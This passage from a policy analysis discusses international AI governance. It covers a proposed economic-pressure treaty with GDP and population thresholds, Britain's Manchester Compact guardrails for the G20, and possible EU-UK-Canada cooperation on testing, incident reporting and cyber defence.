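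All members would publish their thresholds in advance, so that other countries knew what to expect, and would act on them together, so that any retaliation was spread across the group. As more countries joined, those that stayed out would lose more. Amadori and colleagues hope that a superpower would eventually join to gain an advantage over its rival, leaving the last holdouts isolated.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Britain and Canada together would pass the first test, with roughly 23 percent of world output at market exchange rates. They would fail the second by a long way:

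people still needed = 20% × 8.2 billion − 0.56 billion = about 1.1 billion

India could supply that number alone. Without it, Europe would need several large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the head of its atomic energy commission called discriminatory in 1968. India would be unlikely to join an AI agreement that Europeans had written for it, so Europe would have to share with India the say it wants for itself.

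Leicht admires the plan's honesty but thinks governments would never accept it. It has no way to back down, and it rewards any member that defects. Washington could, for example, offer Poland or Japan cheap chips and military protection to leave, and the remaining members would then bear more of the retaliation. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would discourage countries from joining.

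The first step is a problem for Europe because restrictions on American AI services would cut Europeans off from them, which is what they fear Washington will do. Europe would gain a say over the rules but lose much of its access. That might be worth it to a government convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone, but hardly any European government has said anything close to that.

The plan would also be harder to carry out later. Amadori and colleagues warn that a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may accept enormous economic losses to get there. Economic pressure would therefore have to begin before the danger was obvious, when it would be hardest to persuade voters to pay for it.

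### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to work through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can trust that AI does good and is kept from bad actors.

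None of the four guardrails limits training. The first could lead to a limit, because a developer that cannot show it would be able to step in ought not to continue. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A strict reading of the first guardrail would therefore rule out much of what the leading companies plan to do next, but governments that sign it will probably read it less strictly.

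The G20 would give Europe a better seat than MIRI's Council would. The EU is a member in its own right, alongside France, Germany and Italy, and the group normally decides by consensus. India, Brazil and Indonesia are members too. But any member, including the United States, can block an agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China on board. Trump has already rejected international control of AI, so the compact may have to begin with incident reports and shared testing standards. Those would still be useful, since a later halt would need both.

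Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has also chosen to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. Members of Parliament have pressed for stronger oversight at home. Britain would be more persuasive in asking others to accept independent checks if its own companies already had to accept them, although Burnham can reasonably answer that a British law would reach few of the companies that matter.

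### What Europe, Britain and Canada could do together

Britain and the EU could each supply something the other lacks. Britain has more experience of testing, and its institute tested Anthropic's Mythos months before any EU body could. The EU has a general law that compels developers to cooperate, which Britain does not. Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which could add something concrete to the cooperation that von der Leyen has promised with Britain and Canada.

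A useful first agreement could be modest. The three could recognise one another's test results, share incident reports and ask developers for access at the same time, so that no company could give London access while delaying Brussels. They could also use European data centres to train the inspectors that a halt would need. They would not need Washington's approval for any of this, but American companies would have to cooperate for the tests to cover their unreleased models.

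They could also prepare for the possibility that nobody slows down. Leicht recommends that middle powers invest in defences against the misuse of AI, because they cannot control the models. Britain's latest budget includes another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Similar spending elsewhere in Europe would help protect hospitals in Romania and Portugal from AI-assisted attacks, whether or not the United States led a halt.
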